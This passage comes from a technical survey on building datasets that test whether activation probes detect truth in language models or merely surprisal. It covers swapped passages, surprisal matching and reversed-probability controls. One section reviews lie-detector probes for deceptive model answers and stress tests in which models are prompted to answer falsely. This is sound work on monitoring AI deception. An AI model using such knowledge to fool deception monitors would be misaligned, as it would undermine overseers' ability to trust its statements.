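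5. Take the ten most probable sentences, reduce them to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draw one.

Servedio and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1. A true sentence must therefore rank in the lowest tenth, and a false one can have a perplexity at most 10 percent higher than the true one. For tantalum, the procedure with Llama 2-7b gave the symbol "Tm", whereas Azaria and Mitchell had randomly chosen "Cs".

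The filter in step 2 is a weak test of knowledge. With 100 candidates, a true sentence passes even if the model assigns nine false ones a higher probability. For a property with only three values, such as solid, liquid and gas, α|C| is 0.3, so no sentence can pass unless the program rounds up.

The weights in step 4 have less effect than the selection of the ten best candidates in step 5. If the candidates' perplexities run from 10 to 500, sentences with perplexities of 12 and 20 get weights of 0.996 and 0.980, so the draw between them is nearly even. Now suppose the true sentence has the 20th-lowest perplexity out of 200. The ten selected candidates all come from the nineteen false sentences below it, so the false statement is certain to have a lower perplexity than the true one. This probably helps explain why Servedio and colleagues found that false statements in the new dataset often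 had lower perplexity than true ones.

They trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe on either the original or the refined statements, always leaving out the topic on which they tested it. The table gives accuracies for layer 16 of Llama 2-7b:

| Topic | Original test set | Refined test set, trained on original | Refined test set, trained on refined | Refined statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 674 |
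| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 336 |
| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 116 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 326 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | |

The averages fell from about 0.83 to between 0.74 and 0.77. For the other model, OPT-6.7b, accuracy at its best layer fell from 0.72 to about 0.65. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes still work after the matching, and that hidden states encode factuality even where the predicted probabilities do not show it.

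The reversed gap strengthens their case. If a probe had learned from the original data only that high perplexity means "false", it should do worse than chance where the false statement is the less surprising one. The probe trained on the original data still reached 0.74, so it probably uses more than sentence perplexity.

However, equal perplexity doesn't mean equal surprisal, because perplexity averages over tokens and the values differ in length. Suppose the template has 8 tokens with a total surprisal of 20 nats. A true value with one token and 4 nats gives an average of 24 / 9 = 2.67 nats and a perplexity of 14.4. A false value with four tokens and 8 nats gives 28 / 12 = 2.33 nats and a perplexity of 10.3. The false sentence easily passes the perplexity check, although its value is 55 times less probable. One of the chosen falsehoods, which changes the crocodile's habitat from "freshwater"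 to "grassland/savanna", may well be an example. A probe could still use the value's total surprisal or number of tokens.

The procedure can also create a name leak. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some values low perplexity regardless of subject. Selecting for low perplexity will pick these values repeatedly, until a probe can use the value alone as a sign that the statement is false. Their probes couldn't exploit this because they were always tested on a new topic, but a random split would make it possible.

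The refined sets are also small. The Llama set has 1,570 statements, down from 5,472 in the same five topics before refinement, partly because Servedio and colleagues dropped some easy templates about cities. With 116 statements about animals, an accuracy of 0.63 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.72. Both models are also old and have only about 7 billion parameters.

A further test used statements that the models wrote in answer to questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, with GPT-4o mini judging the answers. Probes trained and tested on Llama's answers averaged only 0.59 at layer 16. The loss of the surprisal cue could explain this low score, since the model had produced both the true and the false answers, but other explanations are possible. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time in ten attempts, and a probe that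 detects truth would also struggle with facts the model barely knows. The sentences were also more varied, and the judge may have made mistakes.

### Why the best-known facts have no match

If a model gives the true name a probability q at some point in the text, all other continuations share the remaining 1 − q. No replacement can have a probability above 1 − q, so the surprisal gap is at least

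ln [ q / (1 − q) ]

When q is above 0.5, the minimum gap is positive, so no rival can match the true name. The gap is at least 2.2 nats at q = 0.9 and at least 4.6 nats at q = 0.99. The actual gap will usually be larger because many names share the remaining probability. If ten rivals have a probability of 0.01 each, the gap at q = 0.9 is 4.5 nats.

A tolerance of t nats therefore excludes every fact with q above 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). This limit is 0.73 for 1 nat and 0.88 for 2 nats. Strict matching discards the facts to which the model assigns the highest probability, although those are the ones where a false passage most clearly contradicts what the model learned in training.

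Filtering for facts the model already knows makes surprisal harder to match. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, asks a model for a typical value thirty times, using three wordings of a text-only question. It replaces the value only if at least 24 of the answers agree with it. If that value also had a probability of 0.8 in a passage, the surprisal of any replacement would be at least about 1.4 nats higher. The paper also requires that the model not already believe the replacement value, which tends to widen the gap. These filters suit a study of conflicts with firm knowledge, but a dataset builder can't combine them with a matching tolerance of 1 nat.

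Replacements closest in probability to the original entity may also be partly true. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compares random replacements with other valid answers, such as those that fit another reading of the question or another time or place. On questions that depend on time or place, the model seemed to choose a valid alternative more readily than a random replacement. A former prime minister is a plausible replacement for the current one, but the passage might then be outdated rather than false, which makes its label ambiguous.

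Changing the word order can lower q. After "The capital of Malta is", a model that knows the answer gives "Valletta" a high probability. In "Valletta is the capital of Malta", the model reads the city before "Malta", so it is easy to find another capital that is about as probable in that position. But then the surprise moves to a later word. "Malta" is improbable after "Brasília is the capital of", and a probe that reads the activations after the whole sentence can use that.

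### Why long passages need matching at the entity

A tolerance on perplexity becomes looser as the text gets longer. If both versions have n tokens and their perplexities differ by 10 percent, their average surprisals differ by ln 1.1 = 0.095 nats, and their total surprisals by 0.095n:

| Tokens in the text | Total gap allowed by a 10 percent tolerance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 nats |
| 30 | 2.9 nats |
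| 100 | 9.5 nats |
| 200 | 19.1 nats |

Servedio and colleagues' bound is fairly strict for a ten-token statement. In a 100-token passage, however, a name over 13,000 times less probable than the original would satisfy it if the other tokens were unaffected. Limiting the gap in log probability to 1 nat in that passage would require a tolerance of 1 percent.

It is simpler to match on entity surprisal at the first mention. The bound should also be two-sided: |s(e′) − s(e)| ≤ t, where s(e) is the surprisal of the original entity and s(e′) that of the replacement. Servedio and colleagues' upper bound alone allows replacements to be less surprising than the originals, and a classifier can learn "less surprising means false" just as easily as the opposite. Part of the surprise can fall on the words after the name, so they need a separate bound.

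### Grouping candidates by likelihood

*Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* uses a looser method. It ranks possible replacements by first-token probability to vary the strength of a conflict in news summaries. Each replacement comes from the top 2 to 25 percent, the middle half or the bottom quarter of the ranking. The paper skips the top 2 percent to make sure the replacement changes the fact.

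The paper compares the probability a summarisation model gives to the original name after the original document with the probability it gives to the replacement after the altered document. For a standard fine-tuned model on the XSum dataset, the original name's probability was higher by 0.55 in the top group, 0.59 in the middle group and 0.63 in the bottom group. The top group is therefore the best source of replacements, but its difference is still large.

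A high rank doesn't guarantee a high probability. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates with different first tokens, and the original has a probability of 0.6. Skipping the top 2 percent removes 20 candidates. The best one left is the 21st most probable, so its probability can't exceed 0.4 / 21 = 0.019. That leaves a gap of at least 3.4 nats on the first token.

One of the paper's two rules for accepting a swap keeps an example only if the original entity is more probable than the replacement by at least a set threshold. The rule is reasonable for finding strong conflicts, but it makes the shortcut easier for a probe to use because it selects the passages that surprisal separates most easily. The groups are more useful for making several altered versions of each passage with different surprisal gaps.

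### False passages written by a language model

To avoid clashes with unedited text, a builder can instead have a language model write the whole false passage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, illustrate the problem with the altered sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Their alternative has four steps:

1. Ask the model under study a question without any documents, and have it give an answer and some supporting background.
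2. Replace the answer with another of the same type, and ask ChatGPT to make up evidence for it.
3. Use a separate classifier to check that each passage supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background passage and discard the question if its answer changes. On PopQA, it changed in 2 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the model.

These checks ensure that the passage makes the false claim and that the true one is fairly firmly encoded in the model, but not that true and false passages are similar in style. In one example, the true passage explains that Paris became the capital of the Kingdom of France because of its central location and its history. The false passage makes Néma the capital and cites a listing on an official government website. ChatGPT wrote both, but only the false claim needed an argument to support it. A text classifier could learn to detect such appeals to authority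 without any information about France.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared simple and coherent conflicts on the same facts. A simple conflict is a single false sentence, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis". A coherent conflict adds several sentences praising his tennis, from a template written by GPT-4o. Gemma-2b, one of the six models tested, gave the true answer 78 percent of the time with no false claim in the prompt, 11 percent after the single sentence and 0.2 percent after the coherent paragraph. All six models were below 2 percent after the coherent paragraph.

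Coherence may not be the only cause. The paragraph contains the word "tennis" four times and the single sentence contains it once, and models tend to repeat words from their recent input. The paragraph also ends with an explicit question, which the single sentence lacks.

For a probe dataset, the more serious problem is that the coherent paragraph starts with the same false sentence. The words before "tennis" are the same as in the plain substitution, so its surprisal is the same too. The fluent text that follows lowers the perplexity of the passage but not the entity surprisal at the first mention. To lower that, the passage would have to make the name more predictable, perhaps by describing rackets and serves before naming the sport.

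The style cue is easier to remove. The same model should write the true and false passages from the same instruction, so that the case for Néma is as forceful as the case for Paris. Filling one template with either answer controls style more tightly, since only the name then differs. For another of their datasets, in which a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless counterparts, Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing in only one class and had later pairs use them in the other.

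### A build procedure

Reciprocal swaps and surprisal matching work well together, because a builder can choose which passages exchange names. The average gap for a pair is

G = ½ [ s(Y | A) + s(X | B) − s(X | A) − s(Y | B) ]

where s(Y | A) is the surprisal of name Y at its first mention in passage A. The frequency terms cancel, so G consists entirely of the fit gap. The limit for well-known facts still applies, but some partners will fit each other's passages much better than others. The full procedure could be:

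1. Choose the model and the exact prompt, and collect passages with a single clear answer. Leave out dates and quantities, which can appear in several forms, such as "1970s" and "70's".
2. Ask the model each question repeatedly without the passage, in several wordings, and record how often it gives the true answer.
3. Group the passages by relation, and within each relation by whatever else the wording requires, such as sex, period and number of mentions.
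4. Rule out pairs in which either altered passage would be true, taking account of aliases, former office-holders and questions with several correct answers.
5. For the remaining pairs, compute the surprisal of both names in both passages. A group of 500 passages needs 250,000 values, but the model has to read the text before each first mention only once if the program stores the intermediate results.
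6. Pair the passages so that the absolute values of G are small overall, and drop pairs in which either passage has a gap outside the tolerance.
7. Replace every mention, including parts of names. If Rupert Grint replaces Daniel Radcliffe, a later "Radcliffe" has to become "Grint". Read a sample for broken grammar and for related words such as "German".
8. Split the data so that no pair and no name falls on both sides, then run the text-only and surprisal-only baselines.

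The builder should publish a balance table with the dataset. The numbers below are invented, with standard deviations in brackets. They describe a dataset of reciprocal swaps with a loose tolerance:

| Measure | Original | Altered | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional surprisal of the name (nats) | 13.1 (2.0) | 13.1 (2.0) | 0.50 |
| Tokens in the name | 2.4 (1.1) | 2.4 (1.1) | 0.50 |
| Surprisal with the subject hidden (nats) | 8.0 (2.5) | 8.4 (2.5) | 0.55 |
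| Entity surprisal, first mention (nats) | 4.0 (3.0) | 6.0 (3.0) | 0.68 |
| Average surprisal of the next ten tokens (nats) | 2.50 (0.60) | 2.62 (0.60) | 0.56 |
| Whole-passage perplexity | 12.1 (3.5) | 12.4 (3.5) | 0.52 |
| Classifier on the name alone | – | – | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | – | – | 0.62 |
| Classifier on all surprisal features | – | – | 0.71 |

The surprisal rows apply to only one model, so anyone who probes a different model has to recompute them. The table should also come with the number of passages left after each step and the average probability of the true name before and after matching. If that probability fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the dataset would mostly cover facts the model has only partly learned.

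## Testing a probe where probability and truth disagree

When true and false claims are well matched on probability, a probe that relies on surprisal should perform at chance. A test set can also make the false claims more probable than the true ones. A surprisal probe then gets most answers wrong, which is hard to mistake for a weak truth signal. This reversal also needs less precision than matching, since the false claims only have to be clearly more probable.

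### Four kinds of claim

Crossing truth with probability gives four cells:

- **Probable truth:** a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917.
- **Improbable truth:** a passage gives Sliema as an example of a town in Malta. A model may know that Sliema is there, but many other towns could have filled the same place.
- **Probable falsehood:** a passage says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.
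- **Improbable falsehood:** a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917.

An ordinary swapped dataset consists mostly of probable truths and improbable falsehoods, on which a truth probe and a surprisal probe agree. Improbable truths and probable falsehoods distinguish the two probes. The table gives invented average scores for three probes. A higher score means "false", and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 1.5.

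| | Truth probe | Surprisal probe | Probe using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable truth | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Improbable truth | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probable falsehood | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Improbable falsehood | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC, probable truths and improbable falsehoods | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, improbable truths and probable falsehoods | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Pooling all four cells would give the surprisal probe an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a probe that has learned nothing, so it is better to report the two comparisons separately.

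They also show how much each property contributes. Let PT, IT, PF and IF stand for the average scores in the four cells, in the order of the table. The effect of falsity, F, and the effect of improbability, S, are

F = ½ [ (PF − PT) + (IF − IT) ]

S = ½ [ (IT − PT) + (IF − PF) ]

Adding and subtracting these gives

IF − PT = F + S

PF − IT = F − S

Ordinary swapped passages therefore measure only the sum of the two effects, while the cells where truth and probability disagree measure the difference. An AUROC above 0.5 in those cells means falsity affects the score more than improbability does, but the probe may still use both. With F = 4 and S = 1, for example, the AUROC is 0.92 where truth and probability disagree and 0.99 where they agree. The averages should come from the probe's linear score, xW, because the logistic function squeezes together probabilities near 0 and 1.

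### Marks and Tegmark's control

Marks and Tegmark introduced an early form of this test in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and extended it in a 2024 revision. They built a dataset called "likely" from 10,000 pieces of text without truth values. LLaMA-13B wrote each piece without a prompt, in up to 100 tokens, and the last token was either its most probable choice or its 100th most probable. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending, then tested the probes on true and false statements.

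Some of the statements contained the word "not", which reverses the usual relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. The table shows how a statement's truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
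| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 |

Probes trained on "likely" were accurate on the Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide. On other datasets, especially those where the two are negatively correlated, they did worse than chance. If training on the last word of rambling web text had only left them unable to classify short factual statements, they would have scored near chance. Scores below chance suggest that they were still responding to probability.

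The result shows that a probability probe is a poor truth probe, but not whether truth probes avoid relying on probability. The best evidence on that question comes from statements comparing two numbers, such as "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two". In the original version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark describe truth and likelihood as roughly uncorrelated in these statements, so a probe had little chance to learn surprisal from them. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements still classified over 95 percent of the Spanish words correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a blog post that evaluates about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, Marks adds that truth probes often generalise to the negated statements too.

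Training data makes a large difference, however. In the original experiments, probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities generalised poorly to negated ones. The revision shows why this might happen. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was roughly opposite to the one for their negations, but the two became perpendicular in later layers and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe trained on ordinary swapped passages has the same limitation as one trained only on affirmative statements, because the original name is nearly always the more closely associated one. Adding negated statements to the training data improved generalisation, mostly to other negated statements.

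Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements from the Spanish-word data and measured how far this moved the model's verdict from FALSE to TRUE. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about true statements. A direction computed from affirmative and negated statements about cities, by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one, scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.81 in the 70B model. A direction computed the same way from "likely" scored 0.70 and 0.68. A direction trained only on probability can therefore change a model's verdicts about truth, at least where the two are so strongly correlated, so successful steering on such data is weak evidence that a probe's direction represents truth.

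### Lie detectors and a quiz that rewards wrong answers

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test, for probes that detect false answers by a language model rather than false passages in its prompt. In the main dataset, a model answered questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as a character such as a flat-earther. The truthful answer had the higher likelihood in 83 percent of pairs on average, so lie detectors can take much the same shortcut as conflict probes.

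To reverse the correlation between probability and truth, the researchers gave the model a quiz. In their worked example, each round asks a yes/no question about a number and states the correct answer as a "factual assessment". The model then answers, earning a point if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right. Sixteen rounds of mostly wrong answers precede the final question, making another wrong answer likely. The researchers insert either the true or the false answer to that question and compare the probe's scores. The test has 100 true and 100 false answers. The false answer was more likely in every pair. False answers had an average log-likelihood of −0.001, compared with −4.383 for true ones.

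They tested eight earlier probes and a chat-adapted version of one of them. The table uses the paper's names, which mostly refer to the researchers who introduced the probes. The scores are AUROCs for separating true answers from false ones.

| Probe | Training contrast | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements, some negated | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
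| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as chat answers | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | True statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Zou RepE | True statements after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Cooney DYL | Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
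| Cundy DolusChat | Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MacDiarmid CP | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| New probe | Statements, negations and forced wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With 100 independent answers per class, random scores would usually give an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58, so several of these probes are hard to distinguish from guessing. The two probes trained on true and false statements did very well on Llama. Their training data included negated statements, so it contained some improbable truths and probable falsehoods. The two RepE probes learned from true statements under different instructions, so their training data didn't contrast true statements with false ones. The same probe can also score very differently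 on different models.

All the earlier probes failed at least one of three tests on Llama, but likelihood was not the main reason. In another test, the false answer follows a requested format, such as square brackets, and the true answer breaks it. All the earlier probes except Goldowsky-Dill SD scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on that test. Goldowsky-Dill SD scored 0.96, but it scored 0.00 on a test about a character who privately believes something false. So a probe can pass a likelihood test and still depend on some other feature that usually accompanies truth.

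Passing all three tests is not enough. On Gemma 4, Cooney DYL scored at least 0.99 on each, but 0.17 when the true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character with false beliefs. The likelihood test also has a weakness that swapped passages avoid. Its prompt states the correct answer just before the model replies, so a probe could succeed by comparing the reply with that answer, without using stored knowledge.

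The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues differs from the others mainly in its training data, which covers city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols in three equally weighted formats:

1. The model states a true or false fact.
2. The model states the negation of such a fact.
3. The prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer to a yes/no question. For example, it must always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both answers and label "Yes" as truthful.

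In the third format, the wrong answer received over 99 percent of the probability shared by the two options, so every true answer in this part of the training data is improbable and every false one is probable. Adding this data raised the score on the format test from 0.11 to 1.00 on Llama. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break the correlations that the tests reverse. The increase from 0.89 to 0.98 on answers that all followed a character's instructions is better evidence of a general improvement.

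One of their controls is relevant to swapped passages, which the model under study did not write either. A probe could perform worse merely because the text is unfamiliar. Across all ten probes, average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 when both answers followed the character's instructions, but it was 0.80 when both followed the ordinary assistant's instructions, even though the model would not normally have given the false answers there. Inserted text alone therefore does not explain the failures.

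### When surprise weakens a true signal

High perplexity can also make it harder for a probe to detect truth, without making true text look false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation. For each altered dataset, they measured average perplexity and the AUROC of a linear probe, a small neural network and a prompt asking the model whether the statement was true. They trained new probes on every altered dataset, so a failure to generalise from clean text does not explain the results.

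On Azaria and Mitchell's original true/false statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and this pattern held across four datasets and four model families, although Gemma-3 4B declined very little. Keeping only exam questions that the model answered correctly did not remove the decline. Translation into French or Spanish also lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity is not the only cause. The size of the decline is hard to compare across models because some of the standardised slopes that Haller and colleagues report are below −1, which is impossible if the regression has one predictor and both variables are standardised.

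The four cells can distinguish a weakened signal from a surprisal shortcut. Suppose a truth probe gives average scores of −2 to probable truths and 2 to probable falsehoods, but only −0.5 and 0.5 to improbable ones. The effect of improbability, S, is then zero, because improbability moves the scores for truths and falsehoods towards each other instead of moving both towards "false". With the same spread as before, the AUROC is 0.88 both where truth and probability agree and where they disagree, whereas a shortcut would make the two figures differ. Comparing truths with falsehoods of similar probability shows the weakening, since the AUROC is 0.97 among probable claims and 0.68 among improbable ones.

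Surprisal could also explain the results of Haller and colleagues. Typos make the model less certain of what comes next, so they may reduce the surprisal gap between a true value and a false one. A probe that relied on this gap would then perform worse too. The average perplexity of a whole dataset cannot rule this out, but repeating the experiment with entity surprisal measured separately for true and false statements could.

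### Misconceptions as probable falsehoods

Swapped passages already supply probable truths and improbable falsehoods, but improbable truths and probable falsehoods need new material. Probable falsehoods are hard to make from well-known facts because the true name has most of the probability, which also makes matched replacements hard to find. Common misconceptions can be used as probable falsehoods instead.

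In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is highly likely under a model's training distribution. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them, for a total of 817 in 38 categories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller one answered that the mirror would shatter.

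*How well do truth probes generalise* used TruthfulQA to check whether its probes detected more than likelihood. The post concludes that 94.6 percent of the probes that generalised well to other datasets detected more than likelihood. In the comments, however, its author and Marks agree that TruthfulQA may not separate truth from what people think is true.

Most TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, so a builder of swapped passages needs similar misconceptions about names. For example, many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but a model that has learned the capital is Canberra may assign Sydney a low probability. The builder should therefore measure the surprisal of both names in the passage, using the model under study, and keep only cases where the false name has lower surprisal. Current models were probably also trained on many corrections of famous misconceptions, including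 TruthfulQA's own, which leaves fewer usable cases.

This method has three side effects:

- **The model may share the misconception.** The filter used by Lin and colleagues keeps questions that GPT-3 got wrong, some of which it may not have known. If a model has learned the wrong answer, a probe that detects its beliefs perfectly will call the falsehood true. The builder therefore has to ask the model directly and keep only cases it answers correctly.
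- **Some labels are doubtful.** In two checks, outsiders disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the reference answers, although some of the disagreements were probably their own mistakes. If 6.5 percent of the labels in each class were wrong, even a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.935. Answers about working hours or laws can also become outdated.
- **The wording may be the cause.** Lin and colleagues warn that a model may fail some questions because of unusual syntax, not because it learned a falsehood.

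### Known facts as improbable truths

An improbable truth can test the probe only if the model knows it is true, but the usual check of what a model knows favors probable answers. To establish what a model believes, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers disagreed with the facts. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.5, all five samples will be correct only 3 percent of the time. The remaining facts are therefore mostly ones whose answer is highly probable, at least after a direct question.

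The passage therefore has to cue the name less directly than the question does. An obscure fact can work if it appears where the reader would not expect it, such as a scientist's birthplace in an account of her research. Relations with many correct answers are easier to use. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 Maltese towns, "Sliema" has a probability of 0.02 and a surprisal of 3.9 nats, even though it is a correct answer. The builder can then test recognition instead of recall by asking whether Sliema is in Malta and whether it is in Cyprus. The second question catches a model that always answers "yes".

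If most of the improbable truths contain rare names and most of the probable falsehoods contain famous ones, a failing probe may be responding to how rare a name is rather than how well it fits the passage. The model's knowledge of obscure facts may also be weak, which could move the probe's scores towards the middle for the reason the work on brittle knowledge suggests. Choosing true and false names of similar frequency reduces the first problem but not the second.

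For single sentences, negation is the quickest way to produce both truths with improbable names and falsehoods with probable ones. "The United States did not declare war on Taiwan in 1917" is true, and replacing Taiwan with Germany makes the sentence false and the name more probable. In a longer passage about the war, the sentence about Germany would contradict the rest of the text. Ordinary swapped passages also don't contain the word "not", so a probe may fail on negated sentences for reasons unrelated to surprisal.

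### Priming the false name

An earlier sentence can make a false name more probable. By crossing the earlier sentence with the name in the passage, a builder can try to make all four cells from one fact:

| Earlier sentence names | Passage says Germany | Passage says Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probable truth | Improbable falsehood |
| Taiwan | Less probable truth | More probable falsehood |

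The passages and names are the same in both rows, so neither can explain a change in the probe's scores. But with the invented surprisals given at the beginning for "Germany" and "Taiwan", the earlier sentence has to overcome a gap of 8 nats to reverse the usual relationship in the bottom row. A passing mention of Taiwan probably won't do that for such a well-known fact. An explicit false claim might, since the premise about Brasília made "Valletta" far more surprising in the work by Shi and colleagues.

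An explicit false claim also changes what the context asserts, which is the most serious side effect of the three methods. Suppose the earlier sentence says that the United States fought Taiwan, and the probe then classifies the false passage as true. The probe may be using surprisal, or it may be tracking agreement with the context, as the probes studied by Schouten and colleagues partly did. The model may also have accepted the claim, in which case a probe for the model's beliefs should change its answer.

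Priming may also fail to vary probability independently of the model's truth representation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which helped it predict later tokens. They also report supporting experiments with pretrained models. If large models learn the same pattern, a false opening sentence makes later falsehoods more probable because it marks the text as unreliable. Priming would then work partly through the representation that the probe is supposed to find.

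A true sentence containing the false name helps test whether the probe's score changes because the passage asserts a false claim or because it makes the name less surprising. For example, "In 1917, Taiwan was under Japanese rule" mentions Taiwan without saying that the United States fought it. If this sentence and an explicit false claim change the score equally and lower the surprisal of "Taiwan" equally, the false assertion probably didn't cause the change. If the score changes only after the false claim, the builder has to compare cases with the same surprisal before drawing a conclusion. The builder could also start the passage with several false sentences about unrelated facts, which is closer to the quiz by von Klinski and colleagues. These sentences suggest that the text is unreliable without asserting the claim under test.

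Whichever material fills the cells, the builder should train the probe and fix its settings before testing it on them, then run the surprisal-only baseline on the same cases. If the baseline doesn't fall below 0.5, the reversal has failed and the probe's score is not very informative. Using at least two of the methods also helps, because their side effects differ. A surprisal probe should fail on misconceptions, obscure truths and primed names, whereas a probe that tracks agreement with the context should fail mainly on primed names. Such cases can also improve a probe's training data, but the final test must then reverse the correlation by a method that wasn't used to build that data.

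## What the controls allow one to claim about a probe

A probe that separates altered passages from originals might be detecting that someone edited the text, that the text contradicts the model's stored knowledge, or that the text is false. Each explanation needs different controls. Testing on ordinary swapped passages can't distinguish them, because most of those passages fit all three descriptions.

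### Three claims and their controls

Other passages, such as alias swaps and false claims about places the model has never encountered, fit only one or two of the descriptions. An unedited news report that corrects a mistake the model learned in training is true but contradicts the model's memory.

The news report also shows that a truth probe can at best detect what the model represents as true, because activations contain only what the model computes from its weights and prompt. A fair test therefore uses facts that the model knows.

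For known facts, a false passage always contradicts memory, so separating conflict from truth requires another sentence. After the passage about war with Taiwan, one can add either "The United States fought Germany" or "The United States fought Taiwan" and apply the probe at the end. Both prompts contain a conflict, so a conflict probe should give them similar scores. A truth probe should classify the sentence about Germany as true and the one about Taiwan as false. A probe that detects agreement with the passage would do the reverse.

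| Control | Edited text | Conflict with memory | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions and names in the test data | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Text-only baseline | Needed to show that activations add anything | Needed | Needed |
| Direct questions about what the model knows | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Alias swaps | Should score as edited | Should score as no conflict | Should score as true |
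| Altered passages about facts the model never learned | Should score as edited | Should score as no conflict | Uninformative |
| True or false sentence after a conflicting passage | Not needed | Should barely change the score | Should change the score |
| Surprisal-only baseline | Not needed | Needed for frequency and wording | Needed for all surprisal |
| Probable falsehoods and improbable truths | Not needed | Useful | Needed |
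| Negations and single statements | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Schouten and colleagues provide another control for truth probes. They measured how much a relevant premise changed a probe's output for a hypothesis, and how much an unrelated premise or random characters changed it. Their error score is the change from the irrelevant text divided by the change from the relevant premise, so a perfect probe would score 0. If the relevant premise moves the output by 0.30 and random characters move it by 0.15, the score is 0.5.

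### Whether surprisal is a confound

Surprisal is arguably a confound because rare names and awkward wording raise it without contradicting anything the model has learned. A probe that responds to these features would flag many altered passages but provide no evidence about stored knowledge.

Part of a model's surprisal at a false name comes from the stored fact, so removing all of that surprisal would remove part of what the experiment is trying to measure. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which a model assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" because it has learned which city is the capital. But the paper adds that the model may only have learned that "Paris" ends such sentences more often. Both explanations predict the same surprisal here, and only other tests,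 such as negated sentences, could distinguish them.

A confounder affects the measurement by a route unrelated to the effect under study. Frequency and wording are confounders because they change a name's surprisal whether or not the passage contradicts a fact. A mediator is a step through which the effect occurs. Here the mediator is the false name's improbability, which the stored fact causes and the activations may then reflect. Holding a mediator fixed hides part of the effect.

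The claim therefore determines which parts of the surprisal to remove. If the claim is that a probe detects editing, surprisal is a legitimate cue and does not need to be removed.

To support the claim about stored knowledge, the controls must remove the parts of the surprisal gap due to frequency and wording but keep the part due to the fact. Matching the original and replacement names on their surprisal with the subject hidden can do this. Matching them on total surprisal would create a new cue. If the stored fact adds 3 nats to the gap, equal totals require the replacement to be 3 nats less surprising than the original, or about 20 times more probable, when the subject is hidden. A probe could then learn that common or well-fitting names mark the altered passages.

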